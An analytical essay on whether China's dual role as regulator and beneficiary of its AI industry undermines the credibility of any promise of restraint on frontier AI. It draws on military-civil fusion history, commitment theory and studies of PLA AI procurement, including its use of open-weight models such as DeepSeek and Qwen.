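# China's military-civil fusion and the credibility of its restraint on frontier AI

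## Military-civil fusion and the bodies that run Chinese AI policy

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of joining civilian and defence industry, research and resources so that each strengthens the other. On the military side, it serves the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The policy extends beyond computing to space, shipping and undersea research, but it affects artificial intelligence heavily because civilian companies and universities do so much of the work in that field.

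The Party and the government bodies it directs form a single system of rule, the party-state. It writes the safety rules that China's AI firms must follow, and it also funds those firms, directs them and buys from them, for economic and military ends. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up this arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and describes a state that plans the power supply, computing centres and engineers' training before it invites firms to compete.

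The party-state therefore both regulates AI firms and benefits from what they build. Other governments may have to decide whether to believe a Chinese promise to hold back on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), and that promise would come from a government with its own uses for those models.

### From civil-military integration to a national strategy

Military-civil fusion began under another name in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (军民结合, *junmin jiehe*). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) recounts that Deng encouraged state-owned enterprises with military ties to make civilian and dual-use goods, partly to help the economy and partly to make the defence sector more efficient. This was roughly the opposite direction from what most people now associate with fusion.

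Hu Jintao, then China's president, introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. In her 2019 Strategy Bridge article *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, Elsa Kania considers the change from "integration" to "fusion" profound, though she concedes that it can look like wordplay and notes that official translations often blur the two terms. Under Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, technology is supposed to move from the military into civilian products, as under Deng, and also from civilian firms into the military, which analysts call "spin-on". Xi's government also wants civilian firms to compete for contracts in the defence sector, which state-owned groups have long dominated.

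Xi raised fusion to a national strategy in 2015. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, traces the change to a speech he gave on 12 March that year. Within months, a defence white paper included a subsection on fusion. A Five-Year Plan followed in March 2016, with major fusion projects at sea, in space and in cyberspace.

On 22 January 2017, the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen members, decided to create a central commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the same day in *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) that the commission decides and coordinates major questions of fusion and reports to the Politburo and its Standing Committee. (The word "integrated" in the English headline is an example of the blurring that Kania describes.)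 A different body, the leading group on internet security, was founded in February 2014, as the list of Xi's posts in Quartz's *China's president Xi Jinping now has a dozen titles and counting* shows, but some accounts give that date for the fusion commission. The provinces later set up their own fusion commissions.

At the Party Congress of October 2017, Xi tied fusion to a larger goal, an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力). The phrase is vague, but an article in War on the Rocks, a US national-security website, describes it as a system that mobilises all the resources of state and society to increase China's power. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, reads it more as a process than a structure, one that gradually joins the civilian, national-security and military sectors across central and provincial government and state and private firms,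 with fusion as one component. Cheung cites a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University who credits the fusion commission with the overall design of the new system, so the same body manages both programmes.

### Why the term faded

American officials made the term "military-civil fusion" well known abroad. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China, including private and foreign ones, must share their technologies with the Chinese military. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the charge in January 2020 and added that they must do so "under penalty of law". In May 2020 President Trump suspended entry for Chinese students and researchers with links to organisations taking part in fusion, and in November his administration restricted investment in companies that support the PLA.

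Chinese officials stopped using the term at about the same time. It last appeared in the government's annual work report in 2019, apparently also the last year Xi used it in public, and it is absent from the Five-Year Plans of 2021 and March 2026. Cheung writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism mounted. Liza Tobin, China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, gives a similar explanation in The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024): "We made it radioactive." McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the decline unclear, though they too find that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same.

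Military-civil fusion organisations kept operating as the term faded from official use. The Party Charter, as revised in 2022, still lists military-civil fusion among seven strategies that the Party pledges to carry out. Shandong province's fusion commission was still active in 2025. A laboratory in Qingdao, which a civilian marine institute founded with the PLA Navy Submarine Academy in 2016, dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its research on undersea warfare. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* treats this as concealment and concludes that omission from an official Chinese document is poor evidence about policy.

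The lesson also applies to Chinese statements on AI, where a missing sentence may mean very little. But "concealment" overstates what happened to the goal itself, because a good part of the programme is still in print under another heading. Xi discussed the integrated national strategic system with military delegates in March 2023, and Cheung counted 127 uses of the phrase in major Chinese outlets over the first nine months of that year, against an average of fewer than 20 a year between 2017 and 2021. The 2026 plan devotes a chapter to it. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* points out that the chapter includes "green channels" to speed cutting-edge civilian technology into military use, which no earlier plan of Xi's era had mentioned.

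It is less certain whether military-civil fusion works. Tang takes the green channels as a sign of trouble, since leaders have little need for special routes when the ordinary ones work, and notes that the PLA's own newspaper complained of slow or stalled progress in some regions as early as 2019. A separate analysis in War on the Rocks blames opaque state-owned conglomerates and a persistent divide between military and civilian actors. These complaints are hard to reconcile with Pence and Pompeo's account, in which technology passes to the army more or less automatically. A state can have the power to compel a company and still lack an effective way to buy and use its products. Newer firms with no declared state ownership do win many of the PLA's AI-related contracts, but McFaul and colleagues do not claim to know whether fusion policy is the reason.

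### Who answers to whom

Responsibility for AI in China lies with a dozen or so bodies, whose names tell an outsider little. The table lists the main ones.

| Body | What it does | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | Set the direction of policy for Party, government and army | No higher body in practice; Xi leads both |
| Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission | Coordinates fusion and the integrated national strategic system | Politburo and its Standing Committee |
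| Central Military Commission (CMC) | Commands the PLA | Party leadership; Xi is chairman |
| State Council | China's cabinet; runs the ministries | Formally the legislature, in practice the Party leadership |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of AI services offered to the public | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Drafts AI safety standards and frameworks | National standards administration; takes guidance from the CAC |
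| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industry, sets technical standards, has defence-industry duties | State Council |
| SASTIND, the defence-industry agency | Oversees and licenses weapons makers | MIIT |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and reviews large investments | State Council |
| SASAC, the state-asset owner | Holds the central government's stakes in state-owned enterprises | State Council |
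| Ministry of Commerce | Runs trade policy and export controls | State Council |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Run the police, and intelligence and counter-intelligence | State Council, and the Party's own commission for legal and security affairs |

The last column is a simplification, because every government body in it also answers to the Party. In March 2026, the NDRC presented the national plan to the legislature on behalf of the State Council, but credited the previous year's results to the leadership of the Party's Central Committee "with Xi Jinping at its core" (NDRC, *Report on the 2025 Plan for National Economic and Social Development and the Draft Plan for 2026*, 2026, first page).

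The CAC is the most important of these bodies for AI, and its status is more unusual. It issues rules, grants licences and imposes fines, much as a government agency does. But DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that in 2018 the State Council described it as one institution with two nameplates and listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The second nameplate is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi chairs that commission, and as of August 2022 none of its meetings had been publicly reported. The CAC's director has also served as a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, a link that Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* also records. DigiChina found that the CAC, unlike MIIT, did not publish its budget, and that it had not released the document in which a Chinese agency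 normally sets out its duties and staffing. Outsiders trying to learn how the CAC enforces an AI rule therefore start with less information than an ordinary Chinese ministry would provide.

The PLA takes its orders from the CMC, and neither the CAC nor any State Council ministry can command it. Xi has sharpened this separation between the military and the State Council. Until the end of 2017, the armed police, a paramilitary internal security force, was listed under both. Xinhua's *Armed police to be commanded by CPC Central Committee, CMC* (2017) announced that the force would belong only to the CMC from 1 January 2018. A CAC safety rule for public chatbots therefore does not determine what the army may do with the models behind them.

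In military supply, by contrast, the civilian and military sides overlap well below the top. SASTIND, a civilian agency, supervises the companies that arm the PLA. SASAC owns the large defence groups on the state's behalf, including China Electronics Technology Group and the weapons maker NORINCO. MIIT, which promotes the AI industry, also helps equip the PLA through SASTIND.

Only the Party leadership commands both the military and civilian sides. Xi heads the CMC, the fusion commission and the cyberspace commission, so he oversees the army, the programme that brings it civilian technology and the main regulator of the firms that make that technology. Cheung expects the fusion commission to run the integrated system jointly with the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party set up in March 2023. CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, argues in *Cyberspace Administration of China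 (CAC)* (2026) that in a crisis the CAC would align civilian regulation with the operations of the Ministry of State Security and the military's cyber forces, with the Party's top leadership coordinating them outside the conventional chains of command. This is CLAWS's own assessment, but it is at least consistent with the structure, since no lower office can direct all three.

### Four kinds of restraint

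Restraint means holding back from something one could do. Restraint on frontier AI can take four forms, and it matters which of the bodies above would have to carry out each one.

Slower development means that firms train less capable models than they could, or train them later. A Chinese company might agree not to start any training run above a set amount of computing power for a year. The NDRC and MIIT could help enforce such a limit through their control over investment and industrial policy. Withheld release means that a firm finishes a model but keeps it from the public, for example because the CAC refused to approve a new chatbot. Development doesn't have to slow in that case, because the firm can keep using and improving the model in-house.

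The Central Military Commission sets limits on military use. It might, for instance, forbid officers to let a language model approve a strike. No civilian regulator could issue that order, and outsiders would have trouble seeing whether units obeyed it. Accepting inspection would mean, for example, letting foreign technicians examine a Chinese data centre's records for signs of a forbidden training run. That decision would almost certainly need the Party leadership's approval, and the Ministry of State Security would likely have views on it. It would also be a major change for a system whose main AI regulator has kept even its budget private.

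A promise of restraint is credible when others have good reason to expect the party making it to keep it. The double role could make China's promises less credible, because a party-state that wants advanced AI for its economy and its army has reason to write rules that leave itself room, and to relax them when they begin to hurt its interests. It could also make them more credible, because a party-state that funds, directs and partly owns the industry can make firms stop, whereas a government with less control over its companies might promise to do so and fail. The effect may also differ among the four kinds of restraint, since the power to keep a chatbot off the market is little evidence of willingness to limit a weapon.

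## What makes a promise of restraint credible

A government only needs to promise restraint if it may later have reason to abandon it. If China's leaders saw nothing to gain from a more capable model than an agreement allowed, other governments would have little need for their promise. Theories of credible promises therefore deal mostly with the temptation to break a promise, and with who could punish a government for doing so. Economists and political scientists developed these theories for different problems, including house sales, royal debts and military crises.

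### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up choices. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will stop at $16,000. Saying so achieves little, since both know he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. For this to work, the seller has to know about the bet and be unable to reach the third party, because the seller could otherwise pay that person a small sum to cancel it.

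A promise is more credible when someone can penalize the promisor for breaking it. The "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's privileges, helps a company borrow, because few people would lend to a company that nobody could sue. Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", and he thought that any agreement that leaves an incentive to cheat requires such a power. For a state that promises to limit its AI, the equivalent would be a court, a legislature or a foreign government that could penalize it and that it could not overrule.

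A state can also pledge its reputation, but Schelling noted that the pledge is useless if others can't learn what the state did. In that case, he wrote, the parties may have to base their bargain on something visible, even if it isn't what they care about. Someone who bribes a voter in a secret ballot, for example, can't see the vote, so the payment has to depend on whether the candidate wins. An AI agreement has the same difficulty, because foreigners worry about what a model can do but may only be able to count the chips that trained it.

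Schelling's other remedy was to cut a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they take turns making small contributions, neither ever risks more than one contribution. Two governments might start by notifying each other of large training runs, and agree to limit them only after some years of honest notices.

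### Rulers whom nobody can hold to account

Seventeenth-century England is the classic case of a government that could not make its promises credible. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that rulers can establish a commitment by setting a precedent of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that prevent them from breaking it. They find that rulers seldom manage the first, because they eventually break agreements when they need money.

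The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, ruined their credit even though they had good reason to protect it. They raised "forced loans" under threat and repaid them late. The Crown borrowed £111,891 for one year in 1604–05 and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. Those who lent in 1617 waited until 1628 to be repaid. James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had dropped to £220. Subjects had little recourse, because the king could issue rules without Parliament and both paid the judges and could dismiss them. Chief Justices Coke and Crew lost their posts for ruling against the Crown.

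After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit its spending, and the king could no longer fire judges at will. Parliament had removed two kings within living memory, which made the threat of removal believable. In return, Parliament granted the Crown enough tax revenue to take away much of its motive for seizing money. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now expected repayment.

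Like the Stuart Crown, China's party-state makes the rules, enforces them and has an interest in the outcome. No Chinese court or legislature could hold the Politburo to a promise about AI. The comparison is limited, however, because North and Weingast explain promises that rulers make to their own subjects, whereas a foreign government can respond to a broken promise with sanctions or a larger AI programme of its own.

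Reputation partly substitutes for missing institutions, since a ruler who wants to borrow next year has reason to repay this year. But North and Weingast point out that a ruler whose survival is at stake, typically in a major war, cares much less about next year. Rulers also defaulted when a better source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating there on a larger scale. Both problems could arise with AI. A leadership might break its promise because it thinks a rival's lead threatens the regime, or because it no longer needs the foreign chips that gave it a reason to keep its word.

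### Signals and the price of backing down

Leaders can back up their words in two ways, which Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by ensuring that he will suffer politically if he fails to follow through, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish him for breaking. He sinks costs by spending money up front, for example by mobilising troops. Mobilisation shows that he cares, but the money is gone whatever he does next, so it does not change his incentives when he later decides whether to follow through. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier scholars had often confused.

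In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

Autocrats as well as democratic leaders can tie their hands, because they too can be punished at home, though Schelling suggested that public opinion might bind a democratic government and a totalitarian one differently. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the KGB's cooperation. Party elites can punish a leader if he does not personally control the secret police and if their careers don't depend on him, and foreigners will take this into account if they can see it. In military disputes between 1946 and 1999, countries threatened by a single-party regime responded with military action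 about 27 percent of the time, roughly the same estimated rate as for threats from democracies. The rate was 48 percent for threats from personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the security services and high appointments.

Xi's China fits neither type neatly. It has a ruling party with collective bodies, but Xi heads the main ones and has purged senior officers. In any case, these findings concern public threats. Colleagues who would punish a leader for retreating in front of a rival might not object to a secret breach that made the country stronger, and some would probably have approved it. The prospect of punishment at home for backing down therefore adds less credibility to a promise of restraint than to a threat of force.

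Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They added two mechanisms from the scholarly literature to Fearon's two.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it goes back on a public commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
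| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Instalment costs seem the most useful against secret cheating, because a government that regularly accounts for its chips risks discovery each time. A new testing laboratory shows some interest in safety, but it would not stop the government from training a forbidden model elsewhere. CSET researchers also warn that private firms lead much of AI innovation and may have interests that conflict with their home state's. A government's sincere signal may therefore reveal little about what its companies will do.

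### A simple model

Suppose that a government has promised not to train models above a certain size. Secretly breaking the promise would bring it some gain in military or economic power. There is some chance that others would find out and impose a penalty, such as sanctions or an end to their own restraint. If the government acts only on its interests, it keeps the promise when:

> gain from a secret breach < chance of detection × penalty

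The numbers in this example are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and not estimates for China. If cheating brings a gain of 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must exceed 25 percent to deter cheating. If the gain doubles to 20, the chance must exceed 50 percent. Once the gain passes 40, even certain detection is not enough. Impatience also raises the required chance of detection. If the penalty would arrive years later and leaders count it at half its value, 40 becomes 20, and the original gain of 10 requires a detection chance above 50 percent. North and Weingast's ruler at war discounts future penalties in this way.

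The inequality deals only with what the leadership wants. Whether restraint actually happens also depends on obedience:

> chance of restraint = chance that the leadership means it × chance that firms and the military then comply

A state whose leaders are reluctant but whose orders people follow might have a 0.4 chance that the leaders mean the promise and a 0.9 chance of compliance, which gives a 0.36 chance of restraint. A state with more willing leaders and less control, with both chances at 0.6, would also have a 0.36 chance of restraint. A foreign government that looked only at how often each state's promises held could not tell the two states apart.

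The two states would still call for different policies. In the reluctant but strong state, perfect compliance would raise the chance of restraint only from 0.36 to 0.40, while raising the leaders' willingness to 0.6 would bring it to 0.54. Foreign negotiators should therefore work on the leaders' incentives, through better detection or a larger penalty. In the willing but weak state, raising compliance to 0.9 could also bring the chance from 0.36 to 0.54, so help with enforcement would be more useful.

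The two states would also break their promises in different ways. If the leadership orders a breach, the whole industry can take part at once and the security services can help hide it. A government may instead help expose a breach when a single company breaks the rules against its wishes.

Compliance may also differ by type of restraint. If China's leaders had a 0.4 chance of being sincere, and AI firms would obey their order with a probability of 0.9 and the PLA with a probability of 0.5, a promised limit on commercial training would have a 0.36 probability of being carried out. A limit on military use would have a 0.20 probability.

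### The case against believing a promise

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that the law would more or less make companies in the United States obey a treaty, whereas Party members would ensure that nobody in China obeyed it. In their view, politics takes precedence over any restriction where there is no rule of law, especially in dealings with a rival. They also think that China is behind in frontier models and hardware, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

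The double role strengthens this argument because it raises the gain from a breach. It also makes detection harder, since the regulator and the military customers share a leadership, and no independent court or newspaper could expose what they did. The firms' obedience doesn't help if the leadership is insincere, because firms that stop when the Party orders it will presumably also continue secretly when it orders that. Schelling's corporation could borrow money because a court could rule against it, but nobody within China has that power over the Party.

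Dodge and Hochberg have no direct evidence that China plans to cheat on an AI agreement. They infer it from China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet record on arms control. Their point that China is behind also suggests a reason for it to comply, because a China that benefits from an American slowdown would lose that benefit if caught cheating. This larger penalty deters nobody if detection is nearly impossible, so their argument depends heavily on their further claim that proprietary models cannot be verified.

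Outside inspectors might partly compensate for China's lack of an independent regulator. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, accepts that such a regulator is unrealistic, but notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside two Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. This is a precedent for admitting foreign inspectors, but because it covers only civil sites, it is much less reassuring about military AI.

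### The case for believing it

Governments also break promises because they cannot deliver what they sincerely agreed to. An American president might accept a limit on AI training and then lose to Congress, the courts or the companies' lobbyists. A Chinese leader faces far less domestic opposition. Wang (2026) writes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Chinese founders know the state decides the largest questions about AI, and that no independent group can put organised pressure on policy. Wang expects Beijing to enter AI talks with a more unified position than Washington.

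Wang, a human-rights researcher, means this as criticism, but the same facts support a high estimate of obedience. The small number of firms also helps. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student-contest essay, counts only about two dozen frontier labs across the two countries, most with ties to the state. It contrasts them with the complex commercial links that defeated a decade of trade restrictions.

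High obedience does little to make a promise of restraint credible unless the leaders want restraint, and the argument that they do rests on the Party's fear of losing power. Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent advocate of limits on AI, told CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that Chinese leaders would have reason not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". Elon Musk warned senior officials in China in 2023 that a superintelligence could take over the country, and according to Futurism he believed that the warning "did resonate". Tegmark adds that China issued its first rules on generative AI within a month. This is weak evidence, because the story is second-hand and governments usually take longer than a month to write such rules.

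In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark calls the contest to build AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either finishes before anyone knows how to control the result. If he is right and Chinese leaders agree, China would lose by breaking its promise, and the promise needs no inspectors. The leaders would not have to be certain that they would lose control. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a forbidden model would bring a gain of 10 if it stayed under control and a loss of 200 if it did not. Leaders who put the chance of losing control above about 5 percent would do better to hold back even if nobody were checking.

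*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, collects official statements suggesting that Chinese leaders take such risks seriously. In a July 2026 speech, for example, Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control. In Fearon's terms, China risks little by making such statements, because they set no limit that anyone could catch it exceeding.

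The fear of an uncontrollable system also covers only part of what a foreign government would want China to restrain. AI that censors posts or picks out targets for a drone strengthens the Party's control, and Wang warns that regime security is central to what Beijing means by "AI safety". Even with AGI, leaders who have this fear might decide to build it first, under close supervision.

### Rival ministries and local governments

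Both of these arguments assume that the party-state acts more or less as one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes Chinese AI governance as "fragmented by design", with overlapping agencies that check one another. No Chinese body has both the expertise to evaluate the risks of frontier models and the authority to act on them. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but they cannot make the military, the security services and the economic planners comply. The PLA follows commercial AI separately, through its own teams in cities such as Chongqing and Shenzhen. Firms have also reportedly resisted some officials' attempts to inventory corporate data.

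If this is right, an obedience figure of 0.9 is too high for China. A leader can order firms to stop below a certain level of capability, but someone has to be able to tell when a model has reached it. Local governments could also make enforcement harder. Wang notes that once Beijing has declared a technology strategic, it pushes central and local authorities, banks and companies in the same direction. So far it has pushed them towards more AI, which suits a province that wants growth. It is less clear whether the same officials would shut down a local champion, and cases in which the state has held firms back are better evidence on that question than cases in which it has urged them on.

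Fragmentation also weakens the argument that China could easily cheat. A secret programme that needs several ministries, a provincial government and a few companies gives many people the chance to leak it or use it against a rival. Some of what looked to foreigners like cheating would also be disobedience to the leadership. This makes deterrence harder, because foreigners may be unable to tell the difference. If they punish both the same way, the leadership risks the penalty even when it keeps its word, and so has less reason to keep it.

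*Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) revisited North and Weingast's argument about government debt and concluded that giving more groups a veto makes promises more credible only under certain patterns of political interest. Those who can block a decision have to want the promise kept, so China's rival agencies are not a substitute for the English Parliament. An industry ministry or an army that could obstruct orders from above might well use that power to protect AI development from a limit, while the CAC or the security services might support the limit if they thought a model endangered the Party.

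Asia Society finds a similar problem in the United States, where the government's main centre for testing frontier models relies on voluntary arrangements with the companies and cannot stop a release.

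## How the Chinese military obtains AI from commercial firms

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys some of its AI through public tenders. Military units post requests online, companies and universities bid, and the PLA announces many of the winners. These notices omit classified purchases and rarely show whether a system worked, but they are some of the best public evidence of how much the PLA relies on civilian firms, and therefore of what it would lose if the party-state held those firms back. A larger loss would make it more tempting to break a promise of restraint.

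### From public request to private contract

In 2023 or 2024 the PLA awarded $572,622 to PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed in Shanghai, for a "Big Data Analysis and Artificial Intelligence Application System". Such a purchase starts with a request for proposal, in which a military unit describes what it needs. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The PLA was surprisingly explicit in them, even about space and cyber operations. A unit can explain its needs privately to a state-owned supplier it has known for decades, so the PLA was probably this explicit because it wanted to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry.

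An interested company then has to qualify. Classified projects require clearance, and weapons makers need a licence from SASTIND, the defence-industry agency. The main source on who wins this work is a 2025 CSET study of contract awards by McFaul and colleagues. They report that registering as a military supplier brings government subsidies and a better reputation, but that newcomers still face high barriers to entry.

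Organisations then submit bids. The PLA's award notices name the winner and, in about three-quarters of cases, the price. They list only the three most competitive bidders, so the total number of unsuccessful bidders is unknown. The study's two years of notices list 3,789 organisations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract.

A company that completes a public contract may receive further work by invitation or without any competition, and the PLA does not publish those later contracts. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a trial led to wider use. They can see that PIESAT won its contract, for example, but not whether the PLA later abandoned the system or installed it in every regional command. The unpublished contracts can also be more profitable than civilian sales, which helps explain why firms compete for such small public ones.

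### Who wins

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices using keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers language models and drones, but also logistics systems, virtual-reality training and factory robots. The 2,090 notices with a stated price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract.

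The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts under its parent where the company disclosed a parent. They sorted these organisations into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts won | Total stated value | Average stated value |
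|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 (calculated from the averages) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts but received only about 26 percent of the stated money that went to repeat winners, while state-owned enterprises received about 63 percent. The typical nontraditional vendor is a small supplier, and the group's stated earnings averaged roughly $415,000 per company over two years.

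Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and command systems, won 90 of the 155 contracts it bid for. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

Universities matter more than their share of the money suggests. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114 contracts. MIIT, the ministry that promotes the AI industry, oversees all seven and so supervises some of the PLA's main AI researchers. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates false targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian research institute had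 rated a low risk for military ties, won five.

The PLA's purchases are growing. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent, which doesn't match its own counts). Their stated value rose more slowly, by 12.5 percent to $183.2 million. Full years can't be compared because some data for January to April 2023 is missing.

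McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders, the same share as research institutions and almost the same as state-owned enterprises, at 63 percent. They think this challenges the idea that state groups face little competition. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the data omit unsuccessful bidders below third place, and similar success rates don't mean that the two kinds of company bid against each other. State groups' average contract was more than four times as large, so they may mostly compete among themselves for bigger jobs.

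The label "nontraditional" also needs care because it depends on what companies report about themselves. iFlytek Digital counts as nontraditional, but it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build police surveillance systems in Xinjiang and that the United States put under export restrictions in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included its own executives. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden also counts as nontraditional, though its founder had been a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

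### What the PLA wants AI to do

The requests in the February 2026 study are mostly for software that collects information and speeds up decisions. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted to forecast political events from news and other open sources. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for ways to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American space systems. They also found requests for tools that make or detect deepfakes, recognise people by their walk, and recover deleted data. Some of these tools could serve internal security as well as war.

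The PLA is particularly interested in decision-support software because it hopes the software will make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. This is a reason to expect the PLA to resist limits on military use. A commander who doubts his staff might consider such software necessary, and a rule against relying on it would hurt him more than it would hurt a better-trained opponent.

But much of the list has little to do with frontier AI. For example, a company can use computer vision and good data to build a system that spots ships in satellite images, without training a frontier model. An agreement to stop frontier training would not affect most of this work. Foreign governments that worry mainly about Chinese targeting systems would therefore gain little from such an agreement, but the PLA would also have less reason to oppose it.

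Requests are also weaker evidence than deliveries. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, and they did not count requests by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks. They collected more than 9,000 requests, over three times the number in the collection of awards from the same period, but the requests are not matched to awards, so the difference does not show how many purchases failed. The original documents are no longer online, and they withheld the citations because of their sensitivity, so others have few ways to check the researchers' interpretation.

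### Contract, integration and download

The PLA can obtain a commercial AI model by hiring its developer, by hiring another firm to build a tool around it, or by downloading it. The routes differ in how much the developer has to cooperate.

| Route | Whom the PLA deals with | Must the developer agree? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | The company or university that built the system | Yes | iFlytek Digital's speech and translation system |
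| Integration | A firm that builds a tool around another company's model | Not if the model is open-weight | 100 Trust's contracts for DeepSeek tools |
| Download | Nobody, or only a seller of servers | No | Running DeepSeek or Qwen on an isolated military network |

Of the ways the military obtains AI, a contract with the developer is most like an ordinary arms purchase. iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts included ones for a speech translation system and an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". The developer knows who the customer is, can adapt the product, and could in principle refuse. A regulator that wanted to limit such sales could contact the company and inspect the contract.

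The PLA can obtain AI through an integrator, a less famous company that adapts another firm's model for military use and charges for the work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, publishes the trained parameters of its models, so an integrator can adapt them without paying DeepSeek or telling it. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months had called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Defence companies won a number of the PLA's contracts for AI tools. 100 Trust, a private integrator in Taiyuan with clearance for classified projects, won some of the PLA's largest contracts for DeepSeek tools.

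The PLA can also obtain AI without going through an integrator by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models this way (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A military engineer who copies one of these files creates no contract, and once the model is on an isolated network, its developer cannot see or stop what the military does with it.

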